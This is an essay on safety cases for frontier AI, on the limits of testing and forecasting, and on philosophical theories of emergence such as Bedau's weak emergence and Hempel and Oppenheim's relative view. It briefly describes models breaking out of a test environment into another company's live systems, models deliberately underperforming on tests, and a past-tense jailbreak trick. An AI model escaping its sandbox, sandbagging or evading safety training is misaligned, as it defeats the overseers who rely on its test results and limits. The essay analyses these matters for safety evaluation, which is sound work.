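# Predictable to whom: surprise, emergence and safety cases for AI

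## What a safety case is and where it relies on prediction

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, for believing that people can safely use a system for a stated purpose in a stated setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways. In recent years, AI developers and government institutes have been working out how to write them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models. This is difficult because developers train a model on a large body of data, rather than designing each of its abilities, and discover much of what it can do by testing it afterwards. A safety case for such a model therefore contains forecasts, and people often call behaviour that contradicts those forecasts "emergent". How reliable the forecasts are depends on who makes them and by what means.

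Safety cases began in Britain, where they were formally introduced in the nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to show that a system was safe by following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of a system as a whole (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024). In a safety case, the developer bears the burden of proof, and reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The developer writes the case, an internal or outside reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator decides. The defence, aerospace, health care and self-driving car industries have since adopted the method. There is little empirical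 evidence that it works, though most practitioners believe it does.

### A small example

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. A developer wants to show that its model is poor at finding security flaws in software. This is a claim, a statement about the world that a reviewer can accept or reject, and it is the top claim because everything else in the case supports it. Nobody can check it directly because real software is too varied, so the developer checks a narrower claim instead, that the model scores no better than a junior security specialist on a particular set of test problems. The argument is the step from the narrow claim to the broad one, and it holds only if the problems and test conditions resemble real work. The evidence is whatever supports the narrow claim, such as the scores, the transcripts of the test runs and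 an outsider's check of both.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a piece of evidence, an inference or a claim in a safety case. A reviewer might discover that the grading program marked correct answers as wrong, which undermines the evidence. The reviewer might object that the test problems are short puzzles while real software runs to millions of lines, which undermines the inference. Or someone might show that the model found a flaw in a real product, which undermines the top claim whatever the test scores were.

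### The inability argument

The example is part of an inability argument, an argument that a system is safe because it lacks the ability to cause the harm in question. A developer could also argue, for instance, that safeguards would stop the model or that the model would reliably choose not to do harm. Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it was the simplest and best understood option, and because developers in 2024 were already relying on it, explicitly or not.

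In the full version of the safety case, the top claim is that the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack or help anyone else do so. The developer first lists ways the harm could happen, each with an attacker, a method and a target. One entry might be a technically minded person with no security training who uses the model to break into a power grid's software. The developer then picks test problems to represent each entry. Many of these are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a tester hides a string of characters in a computer system and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Next, the developer sets a threshold, the score at which the model would raise the untrained attacker to the level of a junior specialist. Finally, the developer must show that the testers tried hard enough, because a low score can also come from poor prompts, missing tools or a model that underperforms on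 purpose.

The developer may test only the easiest attacks, reasoning that a model which cannot help with those will not help with harder ones. This shortcut is questionable because it relies on models gaining abilities in order of difficulty. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI abilities as "jagged", meaning that leading systems do well at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones.

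Developers can no longer make the top claim for the strongest models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an article on export controls for AI, recounts an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Several of its most capable models were running in a test environment that the company believed to be isolated. They obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. The models had reduced safeguards at the time, but an inability argument has to cover that condition, because its claim is that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards. The argument can still be used for weaker models and for other kinds of harm. With this argument, it is also unusually easy to see where a safety case depends on prediction.

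### Three places where the argument predicts

Test results describe how one model behaved under test conditions, on the cases the testers tried. The decision to release a model concerns real use, later versions and untested cases, so the developer has to use the test results to predict behavior in all three.

When testers apply their results to real use, they predict that nobody outside will get more out of the model than they did. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case in which that prediction would have failed badly. On a test called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write past the end of a program's allotted memory. Another team, Project Naptime, gave the same model better scaffolding, the surrounding software and tools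 through which a model works. The model then exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can establish a lower limit on what a model can do, but never an upper limit. They allow a partial exception for human misuse, where testers who are better than any attacker at drawing out a model's abilities could in principle give real assurance, though they doubt that present testers meet that standard.

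The gap is as wide for a model's conduct as for its skill. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

Developers keep changing their models and cannot repeat every test after every change, so they set an alert threshold below the dangerous test score and treat a model that stays under the threshold as safe until the next test. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case in which the margin between the two levels allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and scaffolding, and for further training with about a tenth of the original computing power. Once a model has used up the margin, the developer has to write a new case. This approach works only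 if the margin is wide enough. Suppose a developer had set the danger level on the buffer overflow test at 60% and the alert at 40%. A model scoring 5% would have looked far from both, but the new scaffolding would have raised its score past both in one step, without retraining. Barnett and Thiergart add that the warning may not come first, because a single improvement can produce the dangerous ability at the same time as the ability meant to warn of it.

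Tests cannot measure the very low failure rates that some safety cases must rule out. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues, for example, counts a risk as unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event with a thousand or more deaths is one in ten million or higher. If testers run *n* independent trials and see no failure, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would therefore take about three million trials without a failure. At a failure rate of one in a million, a service that handles a hundred million requests a day would still fail a hundred times a day. The formula also assumes that the trials come from the same mix of cases as real use, but attackers deliberately choose cases unlike those tested. Bengio and colleagues note that people have bypassed a model's safety training simply by putting a harmful request in the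 past tense.

Nobody can list every rare case. Goemans and colleagues separate known kinds of cyberattack, which a developer can test for, from new kinds that AI might make possible. For the new kinds, they propose monitoring after release, with a plan to revise the safety case or take the model offline. The safety case then relies on predicting that the developer will react in time instead of predicting the attack, and they list as a defeater that the harm may come faster than the response. Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches evidence directly to the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, with no argument to connect them.

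### Scaling laws and the word "emergent"

The best-known tool for forecasting from one model to the next is the scaling law, a formula fitted to smaller models that forecasts the loss or the test score of larger ones. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. A common form is

*L* = *E* + *A* / *C*^α

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power that goes into training, and *E*, *A* and α are numbers that researchers estimate from the small models. *E* is a floor that no amount of computing removes. If α were 0.05, ten times the computing power would take away about 11% of the loss above the floor. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that loss does fall smoothly in this way as models grow, while scores on single tasks are choppier. In one much-cited example, language models could hardly add three-digit numbers until they reached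 a certain size, and then their scores jumped. A safety case usually concerns a task, such as breaking into a server, so an accurate forecast of the loss may leave its main question open.

Jumps of this kind helped make "emergent" a common word in AI, but people use it for three different things. Some philosophers reserve it for what cannot be predicted from the parts, however much one knows about them. CSET holds that this strong sense does not apply to neural networks. AI researchers often use the word for an ability that nobody predicted. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* combines these two senses by defining emergent capabilities as ones that arise unexpectedly and are hard to predict even with full information about the training set-up. Researchers who study complex systems also use the word for new large-scale structure, such as the order of an ant colony or the prices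 in a market. A biologist could call an ant trail emergent in this sense even after predicting it correctly.

### Predictors, and two senses of "predictable"

Whether an outcome is unexpected depends on the predictor, which may be a person, a formula or another AI model. A predictor is described by its information, computing power, method and time. Surprise is the gap between what a specified predictor predicted and what happened. One can measure it by the size of the forecast error or by the probability the predictor assigned to the outcome.

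*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives a mathematical version of this idea for a fixed budget of data, computing power and time. Each predictor of a given type that fits within the budget assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes and receives a penalty based on how far they lie from what happened. The behaviour's unpredictability for that budget is the lowest average penalty that any of these predictors achieves. A larger budget can lower the unpredictability, though not always to zero. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, even a forecaster who knows this exactly has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. More computing power cannot reduce this error, because it comes from chance.

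Weather forecasting shows how much the choice of predictor matters. For decades, forecasting centres computed the weather from the equations of physics. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, report that neural networks trained on about 40 years of records now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures, using a small fraction of the computing power. Experts had long doubted that this could work, and one estimate was that it would take 10^30 years of records. Results also differ between versions of the same network. Pangu-Weather gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days when it steps forward a day at a time, but for only 2.0 days when it steps forward an hour at a time. These networks also do poorly on extremes without precedent in the records, so a predictor that is excellent on common cases can still be unreliable on rare ones.

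Something is predictable in principle if some possible predictor, with enough information and computing power, could forecast it. It is predictable in practice if a predictor that exists could forecast it in time for the decision and with the resources it has. The weather three weeks from now illustrates the difference. Meteorologists have long put the limit for a detailed forecast at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested that limit with the neural network GraphCast on dates in 2020. They ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that had followed, adjusted the starting conditions to shrink the error, and repeated this many times. The average error at ten days fell by 86%, and in their longest runs the forecasts still had some skill at 33 days.

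So an existing model could have forecast the weather about a month ahead, given the right starting conditions. Nobody could have issued that forecast, because finding those conditions required data on the weather being forecast. The result also doesn't quite prove that the atmosphere itself is predictable that far ahead. When Vonich and Hakim fed the adjusted conditions into another model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%, which suggests that part of the adjustment had only cancelled GraphCast's own errors. On this evidence, weather three weeks out may be predictable in principle, but it is not yet predictable in practice.

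The line is harder to draw with AI models. GPT-4 Turbo could already exploit most of those buffer overflows when testers recorded 5%, and a team with better scaffolding could have discovered this by running the model. Whether the result was predictable in practice depends on whether anyone had such tools in time, and on how hard the testers should have looked for them. A developer who relied on the 5% figure would have underestimated a capability that better testing could have revealed. This leaves open how a safety argument should treat a behaviour that somebody could have forecast but nobody did.

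## The view that emergence is a fact about the system

Some philosophers and complexity researchers hold that a property is emergent because of how it arises from the parts of a system, regardless of what anyone expects. They therefore reject equating "emergent" with "surprising", which would make GPT-4 Turbo's skill with buffer overflows emergent for the testers who missed it but not for the team with better scaffolding, although the model was the same.

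The oldest form of this view is strong emergence. The British philosopher C. D. Broad argued in 1925 that nobody could deduce certain properties of living bodies from their chemical constituents, however long they studied those constituents separately or in other combinations. Thorén and Gerlee (2010) explain in *Weak Emergence and Complexity* that observers could still find a regular link between a structure and a property and state it as a law, but the law would be a brute fact with no deeper explanation. David Chalmers, a contemporary philosopher of mind, similarly claims that complete physical knowledge of a brain would not let anyone deduce its owner's conscious experience. No observer could deduce properties of this kind, so whether they are emergent does not depend on who is observing. The weakness of the view is a shortage of examples. Chemistry was a favourite until quantum mechanics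 explained chemical bonds. The philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) complains in *Weak Emergence* that defenders kept citing the same few papers, by then about 25 years old.

### Weak emergence and the Game of Life

Bedau offers a replacement that needs no brute laws. It applies to a system of small parts, with a rule that fixes how each part changes from one moment to the next. The small-scale facts are the state of every part, the rule, and whatever enters the system from outside. A large-scale property is weakly emergent if someone could derive it from these facts, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule to the parts repeatedly and seeing whether the property appears.

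Many familiar properties fail this test. An object's weight is the sum of the weights of its parts. The position of an ideal pendulum at time *t* is

*x*(*t*) = *A* cos(ω*t*)

where *A* is the size of the swing and ω is its angular frequency, so one can work out where the bob will be after a million swings without following any of them. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, contrasts the pendulum with the ball in a pinball machine. Physicists understand the mechanics of both, but apparently the only way to learn where the ball will be is to follow it from bumper to bumper.

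Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in the 1960s. It runs on an unlimited grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a living cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.

Some patterns are easy to follow by hand, such as three living cells in a vertical line. The top and bottom cells have one living neighbour each, so they die, while the middle cell has two and survives. The dead cells to its left and right each touch all three living cells, so both come to life, and the line is now horizontal. By the same reasoning, the next step makes it vertical again. We can therefore tell that this pattern, called a blinker, will be vertical after a million steps without simulating them. Another pattern, the glider, reappears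 every four steps one cell further along a diagonal.

The R pentomino, five living cells in a shape a little like the letter R, behaves quite differently. In the first step its middle cell dies because it has four living neighbours, and two dead cells come to life, which makes six. After that the pattern spreads irregularly, scattering debris and gliders. Some patterns grow for ever by producing new gliders without end. The rule and the starting cells determine whether this one does, but as far as anyone knows the only way to find out is to run the game. Bedau reports in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (2002) that the growth stops after 1,103 steps, leaving only blinkers and motionless patterns in a region of 51 by 109 cells, apart from some gliders that have escaped. On Bedau's definition, the end of the growth is a weakly emergent property.

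### "In practice in principle"

Bedau's definition of weak emergence concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anybody has found them. He therefore denies that weak emergence is a fact about human limits, even though people need computers to run such simulations. If someone discovered a formula for the R pentomino's growth, that would show that the property had never been weakly emergent. If no formula exists, even an enormously fast calculator would have to go through the 1,103 steps. Tabatabaei Ghomi quotes Bedau's phrase for such outcomes, "unpredictable in practice in principle". They are unpredictable in practice because nobody can work them out from the small-scale facts without going through the steps, even though those facts determine them. This is true in principle because no possible calculator could skip those steps.

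The phrase still allows for forecasts. A weakly emergent outcome can be predictable in principle, and even in practice, if somebody can run the simulation before the event. Someone who played the R pentomino at one step a second would need about 18 minutes to reach the end, but a computer can get there in a fraction of a second, so the player can learn the outcome in advance. AI developers are often in this position because they can run a model before they release it, but they don't have a list of the inputs it will receive.

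Critics nevertheless said that weak emergence existed only in the mind. *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (Bedau, 2008) considers three versions of this charge. Some critics thought that only strong emergence, with its new causal powers, would count as a real feature of the world. Bedau answers that the network of causes among the parts is also real, and that weak emergence is a distinctive kind of large-scale pattern in it. Others thought, as the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim had in 1948, that people call things emergent only while they are ignorant of a simpler explanation. But this objection does not apply where no simpler explanation exists.

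The remaining objection is that complexity is relative to human beings, and that a cleverer creature might find the same explanation simple. Bedau replies that the explanation is incompressible. Any true, complete and accurate explanation of the outcome has to "crawl the causal web", following each local interaction in turn, and greater intelligence does not shorten it. This is a good answer if some processes have no short cuts, but for the R pentomino the only evidence is that nobody has found one.

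### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome faster than by running it step by step. His examples are rows of black and white cells, in which each cell's colour depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. A rule assigns black or white to each of the eight possible colour combinations of those three cells, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. Some soon produce uniform rows or repeating patterns. Others, such as rule 90 and rule 110, can produce irregular patterns, and Wolfram claims that in these cases the only way to find the outcome is to run the rule.

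An irregular appearance is poor evidence for this claim. Under rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of the two cells diagonally above it is black. If black is 1 and white is 0, and only whether a sum is odd or even matters, each cell is the sum of those two cells. Each of those is in turn the sum of two cells in the row above it. Two of these four cells are the same cell counted twice, so they cancel, leaving the sum of the cells two places to the left and two places to the right. Two steps of rule 90 therefore equal one step of the same rule at twice the distance. Repeating this doubling shows that a cell's colour after 1,024 steps depends on only two cells of the starting row. In Bedau's terms, that colour was never weakly emergent, even for people who had not noticed the short cut.

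Rule 110 is a better candidate. The mathematician Matthew Cook proved that, with the right starting row, it can carry out any computation that a computer can. Alan Turing had shown that no single method can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. This result, known as the halting problem, also applies to rule 110, so no single method can forecast it in every case. Tabatabaei Ghomi thinks this is the closest reading of Wolfram's claim, but points out that several methods might each handle a broad group of starting rows and together cover all the cases anyone cares about. Wolfram also conjectures that every natural process that does not settle into a constant or repeating pattern has the same computing power as rule 110, but gives no formal proof.

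### Three programs for counting bacteria

Another way to define irreducibility is by speed, and Tabatabaei Ghomi tests this definition on a small problem. A bacterium and all its descendants divide in two every generation, and none of them die. How many bacteria are there after *n* generations?

Program A goes through the bacteria one by one and adds one for each, which takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 additions. Program B doubles the total once per generation, so it takes *n* steps. Program C calculates 2ⁿ by repeated squaring, so its number of steps grows only with the logarithm of *n*. For 20 generations, A needs 1,048,575 additions, B needs 20 doublings and C needs about five multiplications. Program A is reducible because B and C reach the same result in far fewer steps.

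Suppose that C did not exist and that B were the fastest program possible. On one formal definition, B would then be irreducible, because no other program's number of steps would grow more slowly and the only alternative, A, would pass through the same generations. But the definition compares only how the number of steps grows as *n* becomes very large. A wasteful version of B that takes more steps, still in proportion to *n*, would therefore also count as irreducible, even though the original B finishes first and can predict its result. Even A is faster than the wasteful version until about the tenth generation. The guarantee that nothing can overtake an irreducible process holds only as time goes to infinity.

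Bedau can accept most of this. B predicts its wasteful copy by going through the same generations more efficiently. That is still simulation, and weak emergence rules out only other kinds of derivation. The example is a stronger objection to Wolfram's claim that a predictor must go through as many steps as the process itself.

### What approximation can do

Another weakness appears when an approximate answer is enough. Some writers call a process irreducible if forecasting it is as hard as the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of towns and back to the start. By one estimate that Tabatabaei Ghomi cites, a computer made of all the atoms in the universe would need 10⁶² centuries to solve it for 100 towns, presumably by checking every route. But delivery companies plan good routes every day using fast approximate methods, and one group of researchers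 has shown that even an amoeba can find approximate solutions.

Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld applied the same idea to Wolfram's automata in 2006. They used coarse-graining, which meant merging neighbouring cells into blocks, giving each block a single colour and looking for a simpler rule that the blocks obeyed. They found such rules for automata that Wolfram classes as irreducible. The rules left out the fine detail of the cells but made the future of the blocks easy to calculate.

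The usefulness of a coarse forecast depends on which details it keeps. In Tabatabaei Ghomi's example, rule 110 becomes rule 0, under which every cell turns white. This forecast is always right but gives almost no information. Similarly, anyone can predict that a language model will answer in grammatical English, but that doesn't help a reviewer who wants to know whether the answer will contain a working attack on a server.

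### Grading predictions

Tabatabaei Ghomi's wider point is that predictions come in grades, and that even the best scientific ones fall short of perfection. The Brier score, which meteorologists use, makes this visible. Its formula is

*B* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Σⱼ (*p*ᵢⱼ − *E*ᵢⱼ)²

where *n* is the number of forecasts, *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that the forecaster gave to outcome *j* on occasion *i*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0. With two possible outcomes, such as rain and sun, the worst score is 2. Tabatabaei Ghomi imagines four forecasters during ten days on which it always rains.

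| Forecaster | Confidence in each forecast | Days right out of ten | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archangel | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| Cautious | 60% | 6 | 0.48 |
| Bold | 90% | 6 | 0.66 |
| Demon | 100% | 0 | 2 |

Cautious and Bold make the same forecasts and differ only in confidence. When Bold is right, the day's score is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02. When Bold is wrong, it is 0.9² + 0.9², or 1.62. Bold is right 60% of the time, so the average is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 1.62, or 0.66. Someone who knew nothing and gave rain a 50% chance every day would get a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.5, nearly matching Cautious.

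No point on this scale marks where the weather stops being predictable. Other scores could reward precision, forecasts further ahead, or skill in more kinds of climate, and they too would put forecasters on a range. Computational irreducibility rules out only the far end of that range, namely forecasts for all cases, over unlimited time, or with perfect precision and certainty. It leaves open whether somebody could do as well as Cautious, or much better.

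### A dilemma for Bedau

Bedau therefore has to say how good a forecast must be for an outcome to count as predictable. If the forecast must be complete and exact, and made without running the process, then every physical system is emergent and the word distinguishes nothing. Nobody can forecast the exact future state of even a real pendulum, with its friction and draughts. If a less exact forecast is enough, irreducibility no longer guarantees that an outcome is unpredictable, and somebody has to decide how exact the forecast must be. That decision depends on what the forecaster wants and can do, which brings back the dependence on observers that Bedau set out to avoid.

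Bedau's best defence is to separate derivation from prediction, so that a successful forecast is no evidence against weak emergence. In a variant that Bedau calls 3-3 Life, a cell is alive at the next step only if exactly three of its neighbours are alive now. Every starting pattern soon shrinks to a few blinkers and motionless shapes, and anyone who has watched some of them can forecast that the next will do the same. Bedau still counts the behaviour as weakly emergent, because the forecast rests on experience and only a simulation can derive the exact result with certainty from the rule and the starting cells.

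This also answers the objection that weak emergence is trivial, at least for formal systems. In All Life, another of Bedau's variants, every cell is alive at the next step whatever came before, so any question about the future has an immediate and exact answer. Nothing in All Life is weakly emergent, nor is the swing of an ideal pendulum. But it is hard to name a natural system whose exact state anyone could derive by a shortcut, so the objection still applies to natural systems.

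A trained language model is closer to the Game of Life than to a real pendulum. Its weights are numbers in a file, and together with the input and the random numbers that help choose each word, they determine what it writes. The exact standard makes sense here but is of little use. Nobody knows a general shortcut to the exact output of a large model, so nearly everything such a model writes, whether a soup recipe or a server attack, would probably count as weakly emergent.

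Thorén and Gerlee raise a related objection. The systems that interest complexity researchers have large-scale regularities, and a regularity is a short cut because it lets people forecast without following every part. If Bedau's definition forbids all short cuts, the only systems that count as emergent may be ones with no large-scale order worth describing. Bedau could again reply that laws people learn by observation are not derivations, but this saves the definition only by setting aside the short cuts that forecasters actually use.

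Bedau suggests that emergence could be a matter of degree, and Tabatabaei Ghomi welcomes the idea because prediction also comes in degrees. But irreducibility does not, and when the philosopher Paul Hovda tried to count the amount of simulation needed, the count depended on the formal language used to describe the system. Weak emergence still describes how a system produces its behaviour, but it cannot support the claim that nobody could have forecast that behaviour well.

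### Emergence as structure

If difficulty of derivation is not enough, emergence might depend on the kind of order a system produces. The philosopher Philippe Huneman added a requirement of stable large-scale regularities. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Nora Berenstain (2020) argues that such a condition is needed because Bedau's definition counts noise as emergent. A cellular automaton can start in either an orderly or a random-looking state and end in a random-looking one, and simulation may be the only way to derive the result. That result would be weakly emergent on Bedau's definition, although it has no organisation to explain.

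Berenstain therefore requires that the large-scale state also be compressible, meaning that some description of it is shorter than a list of all its cells. Berenstain's example is a grid of 12 by 12 cells, 28 of them black, which takes 144 bits to list cell by cell. Berenstain puts a shorter description at 29 bits, but this leaves out most of the information about where the black cells are. A description that gives the number of black cells and then identifies which of the possible arrangements it is takes about 107 bits, so the grid is still compressible. But this calculation uses only the number of black cells, so 28 black cells scattered at random would also pass. Berenstain accepts that the threshold is low and means it to exclude only complete randomness.

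The formal measure behind this is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pattern. It depends little on the choice of programming language, because a translator between two languages adds only a fixed length, although that length can matter a good deal for short patterns. This makes it attractive to anyone who wants a standard that does not vary with the observer. But it also counts as highly compressible a case that Berenstain wants to exclude, in which an automaton turns a simple starting row into a large and apparently random pattern. A short program can reproduce that pattern using only the rule, the starting row and the number of steps.

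This view is also hard to apply in practice, because no general method can find the shortest program for a pattern. Writing a short program proves that the pattern is compressible, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it isn't. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a pattern has structure even if there is a correct answer, and some researchers prefer measures defined for observers with limited computing power.

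Berenstain can also draw on the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross, who add that a real pattern must be projectible, meaning that it carries over to cases nobody has yet observed. Many curves can be drawn through a share's past prices, but only a few, if any, will help to forecast next month's. This condition is more useful than compressibility alone, and it ties emergence to successful prediction on the large scale rather than to failed prediction on the small scale.

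The philosopher Jessica Wilson doubts that accounts like these describe anything beyond human knowledge. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, raises the question of whether emergence is at best a matter of how people know or represent things. Against Bedau, Wilson has objected that a pattern may be hard to derive and still be nothing more than its parts, with no causal independence. Berenstain replies by citing Gödel's incompleteness theorem. No consistent set of axioms that a computer could list yields every truth of arithmetic, and mathematicians treat this as a fact about formal systems, not a weakness of human minds. The comparison shows that a limit on derivation can be objective. It does not show that large-scale patterns have causal independence, but a forecaster does not need them to have it.

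David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell apply a structural view to AI in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025). In complexity science, they argue, a property is emergent when a few large-scale variables can replace a detailed account of the parts, as temperature and pressure can replace an account of every molecule in a gas. To show that an ability has emerged in a language model, researchers would need evidence that the network has formed a new, more efficient internal description of its task. Neither a sudden rise in a test score nor the researchers' surprise is evidence of this.

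For example, a model might add three-digit numbers by storing separate answers for many of the 810,000 ordered pairs, or by using a compact internal procedure for adding digits and carrying. On the structural view, only the procedure would be emergent. This would be true even if a scaling law had forecast the procedure's effect on the score exactly and the effect of memorisation had astonished the developer.

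On this view, researchers can test whether a capability is emergent by examining the network, without asking whether anyone expected it. But emergence in this sense doesn't determine whether a model is dangerous. A model that has memorised a working attack can do harm without any new internal structure, and some new structures, such as a compact procedure for addition, are harmless.

### Is AI unpredictable in principle?

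In *Unpredictability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the much stronger claim that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system more intelligent than they are, even if they know its goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could always predict the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the assumption that the system is more intelligent.

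Tabatabaei Ghomi's objection to Wolfram applies here almost word for word, because "precisely" and "consistently" require predictions to be exact and always right. A chess beginner cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict with great confidence that the grandmaster will beat another beginner. The proof likewise leaves room for forecasts that are approximate or right in most cases, and for forecasts about classes of action, such as that a system without network access will not send an email.

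Tabatabaei Ghomi is right that science can do without perfect forecasts, but a safety case may have to rule out very rare failures. A developer can accept an imprecise forecast, since it does not matter which harmless sentence the model writes. It is much harder to accept a forecast that does not hold in nearly every case. Even so, the halting problem excludes only a single method that works for all programs, and a developer has one particular model to assess.

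Yampolskiy's argument also depends more on the observer than it appears to. It compares an AI system with a person, so it does not show that an equally capable system could not predict the first. It also does not rule out that a person could predict the system by running an exact copy on the same inputs and reading off the result. That person would be no more intelligent than before, but would have a different method of prediction and far more computing power.

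## The view that emergence depends on who is predicting

The rival view is that "emergent" describes a relation between a system and someone trying to predict it, so the same behaviour could be emergent for one team of testers and not for another. People who hold this view can still treat emergence as real, but they have to say what it is relative to. Early versions made it relative to a scientific theory, and recent ones make it relative to a limit on computing power.

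### Relative to a theory

Hempel and Oppenheim gave the classic statement of this view in 1948. Earlier writers had called the liquidity of water emergent because nobody could have predicted it from hydrogen and oxygen. They didn't call its weight emergent, since that is the sum of the weights of its parts. Hempel and Oppenheim agreed that such claims concern more than a feeling of surprise, but objected that nobody can say whether a property is predictable from the parts without specifying what the parts are, which facts about them may be used, and which theory.

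Whether a property counts as emergent depends on which parts we consider and which facts about them we may use. The volume of a brick wall is the sum of the volumes of its bricks, but not of its molecules. If we may use every fact about hydrogen, including that it forms a clear liquid when it combines with oxygen, then nothing about water is emergent. If we may use too few facts, trivial properties become emergent. For example, two 1.5-volt batteries give 3 volts in series and 1.5 volts in parallel, so nobody can work out the total from the separate voltages without knowing the wiring.

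Hempel and Oppenheim define a property as emergent relative to a theory, a division of the object into parts and a class of facts about those parts if nobody can deduce the property from those facts with that theory. Their example is a form of lactic acid that rotates polarised light. A chemist can predict this from the arrangement of the atoms only if they know the law that a molecule has this effect if it contains one carbon atom bound to four different atoms or groups. Emergence therefore has "no absolute, but a relative character", and a property can stop being emergent when the theory improves.

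C. D. Broad had claimed that some properties could not be predicted before anyone observed them. Chemists, for example, had to study silver chloride itself to learn its properties. Hempel and Oppenheim answered with the case of germanium. In 1871, 15 years before anyone found it, Dmitri Mendeleev used regularities among the known elements to predict its existence and several of its properties. Hempel and Oppenheim added that even predicting the weight of water from the weights of its components relies on experience, because people had to learn that weights add up, and relativity shows that they don't do so exactly. They also thought that belief in absolute unpredictability encouraged scientists to give up.

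Hempel and Oppenheim's definition ignores how much work a deduction takes. The fate of the R pentomino follows from the rule and the starting cells, so by their definition it was never emergent, even before anyone had worked through the 1,103 steps. Nor is the output of a language model emergent, even if the person who holds its weights has no idea what the model will do. To describe that person's position, the relative view needs an observer with limited powers of deduction.

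### Design, observation and surprise

Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère introduced such an observer in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999). Artificial life is a field whose researchers build lifelike systems in software, robots and other media. Some of them, the three complained, called any striking result emergent and then felt excused from explaining it. They proposed a test with three conditions, modelled on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence:

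- **Design.** The designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components in one language.
- **Observation.** An observer who fully knows the design describes the behaviour of the whole system in another language.
- **Surprise.** The link between the two descriptions is not obvious to that observer.

One of their examples is a simulated ant that walks on a grid of black and white squares. When it lands on a white square, it paints the square black and turns right. When it lands on a black square, it paints the square white and turns left. Over tens of thousands of moves, the ant builds a "highway", a repeating strip of fixed width that extends for ever in one direction. The ant passes the test because its design consists only of rules about squares, colours and turns, and the highway surprises even someone who knows those rules by heart.

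One robot follows walls by combining two routines, one for seeking walls and another for avoiding obstacles. The AI researcher Luc Steels called this behavior emergent because neither routine uses the robot's distance from the wall as a category. Ronald and colleagues disagreed, because an observer who knows the two routines can readily work out what they will do together.

The test depends on how hard it is for the observer to bridge the gap between the two descriptions. Astonishment alone is not enough, because people are easily astonished. The verdict on the same system can therefore change over time. In 1987 a programmer produced lifelike flocks of simulated birds from three rules: avoid close neighbours, match their heading, and stay near their average position. The flock parted around obstacles and rejoined, and researchers took it as a clear case of emergence. By 1999 the technique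 was so common in computer graphics that Ronald and colleagues thought the flock might no longer pass the test.

The flocks also show that "surprise" in the test covers both a failure to forecast and a failure to explain. An animator who has seen a hundred flocks expects the next one to part around a pillar, but may still be unable to explain how the three rules produce this. Ronald and colleagues mention a stricter idea from Peter Cariani, who defined emergence as the deviation of a system's behaviour from an observer's model of it. They remark that anyone who accepts this definition would want to write down their expectations before the experiment. Others can then check the surprise against the written forecast instead of relying on someone's memory of being surprised.

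### Three kinds of surprise in engineering

In *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life* (2000), Ronald and Sipper applied the test to products people have to rely on. They distinguished unsurprise, unsurprising surprise and surprising surprise.

Classical engineers want unsurprise. In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) imagine an engineer who paints lines through an office for a mail cart to follow. The engineer needs only geometry and experience with such carts to work out where it will go.

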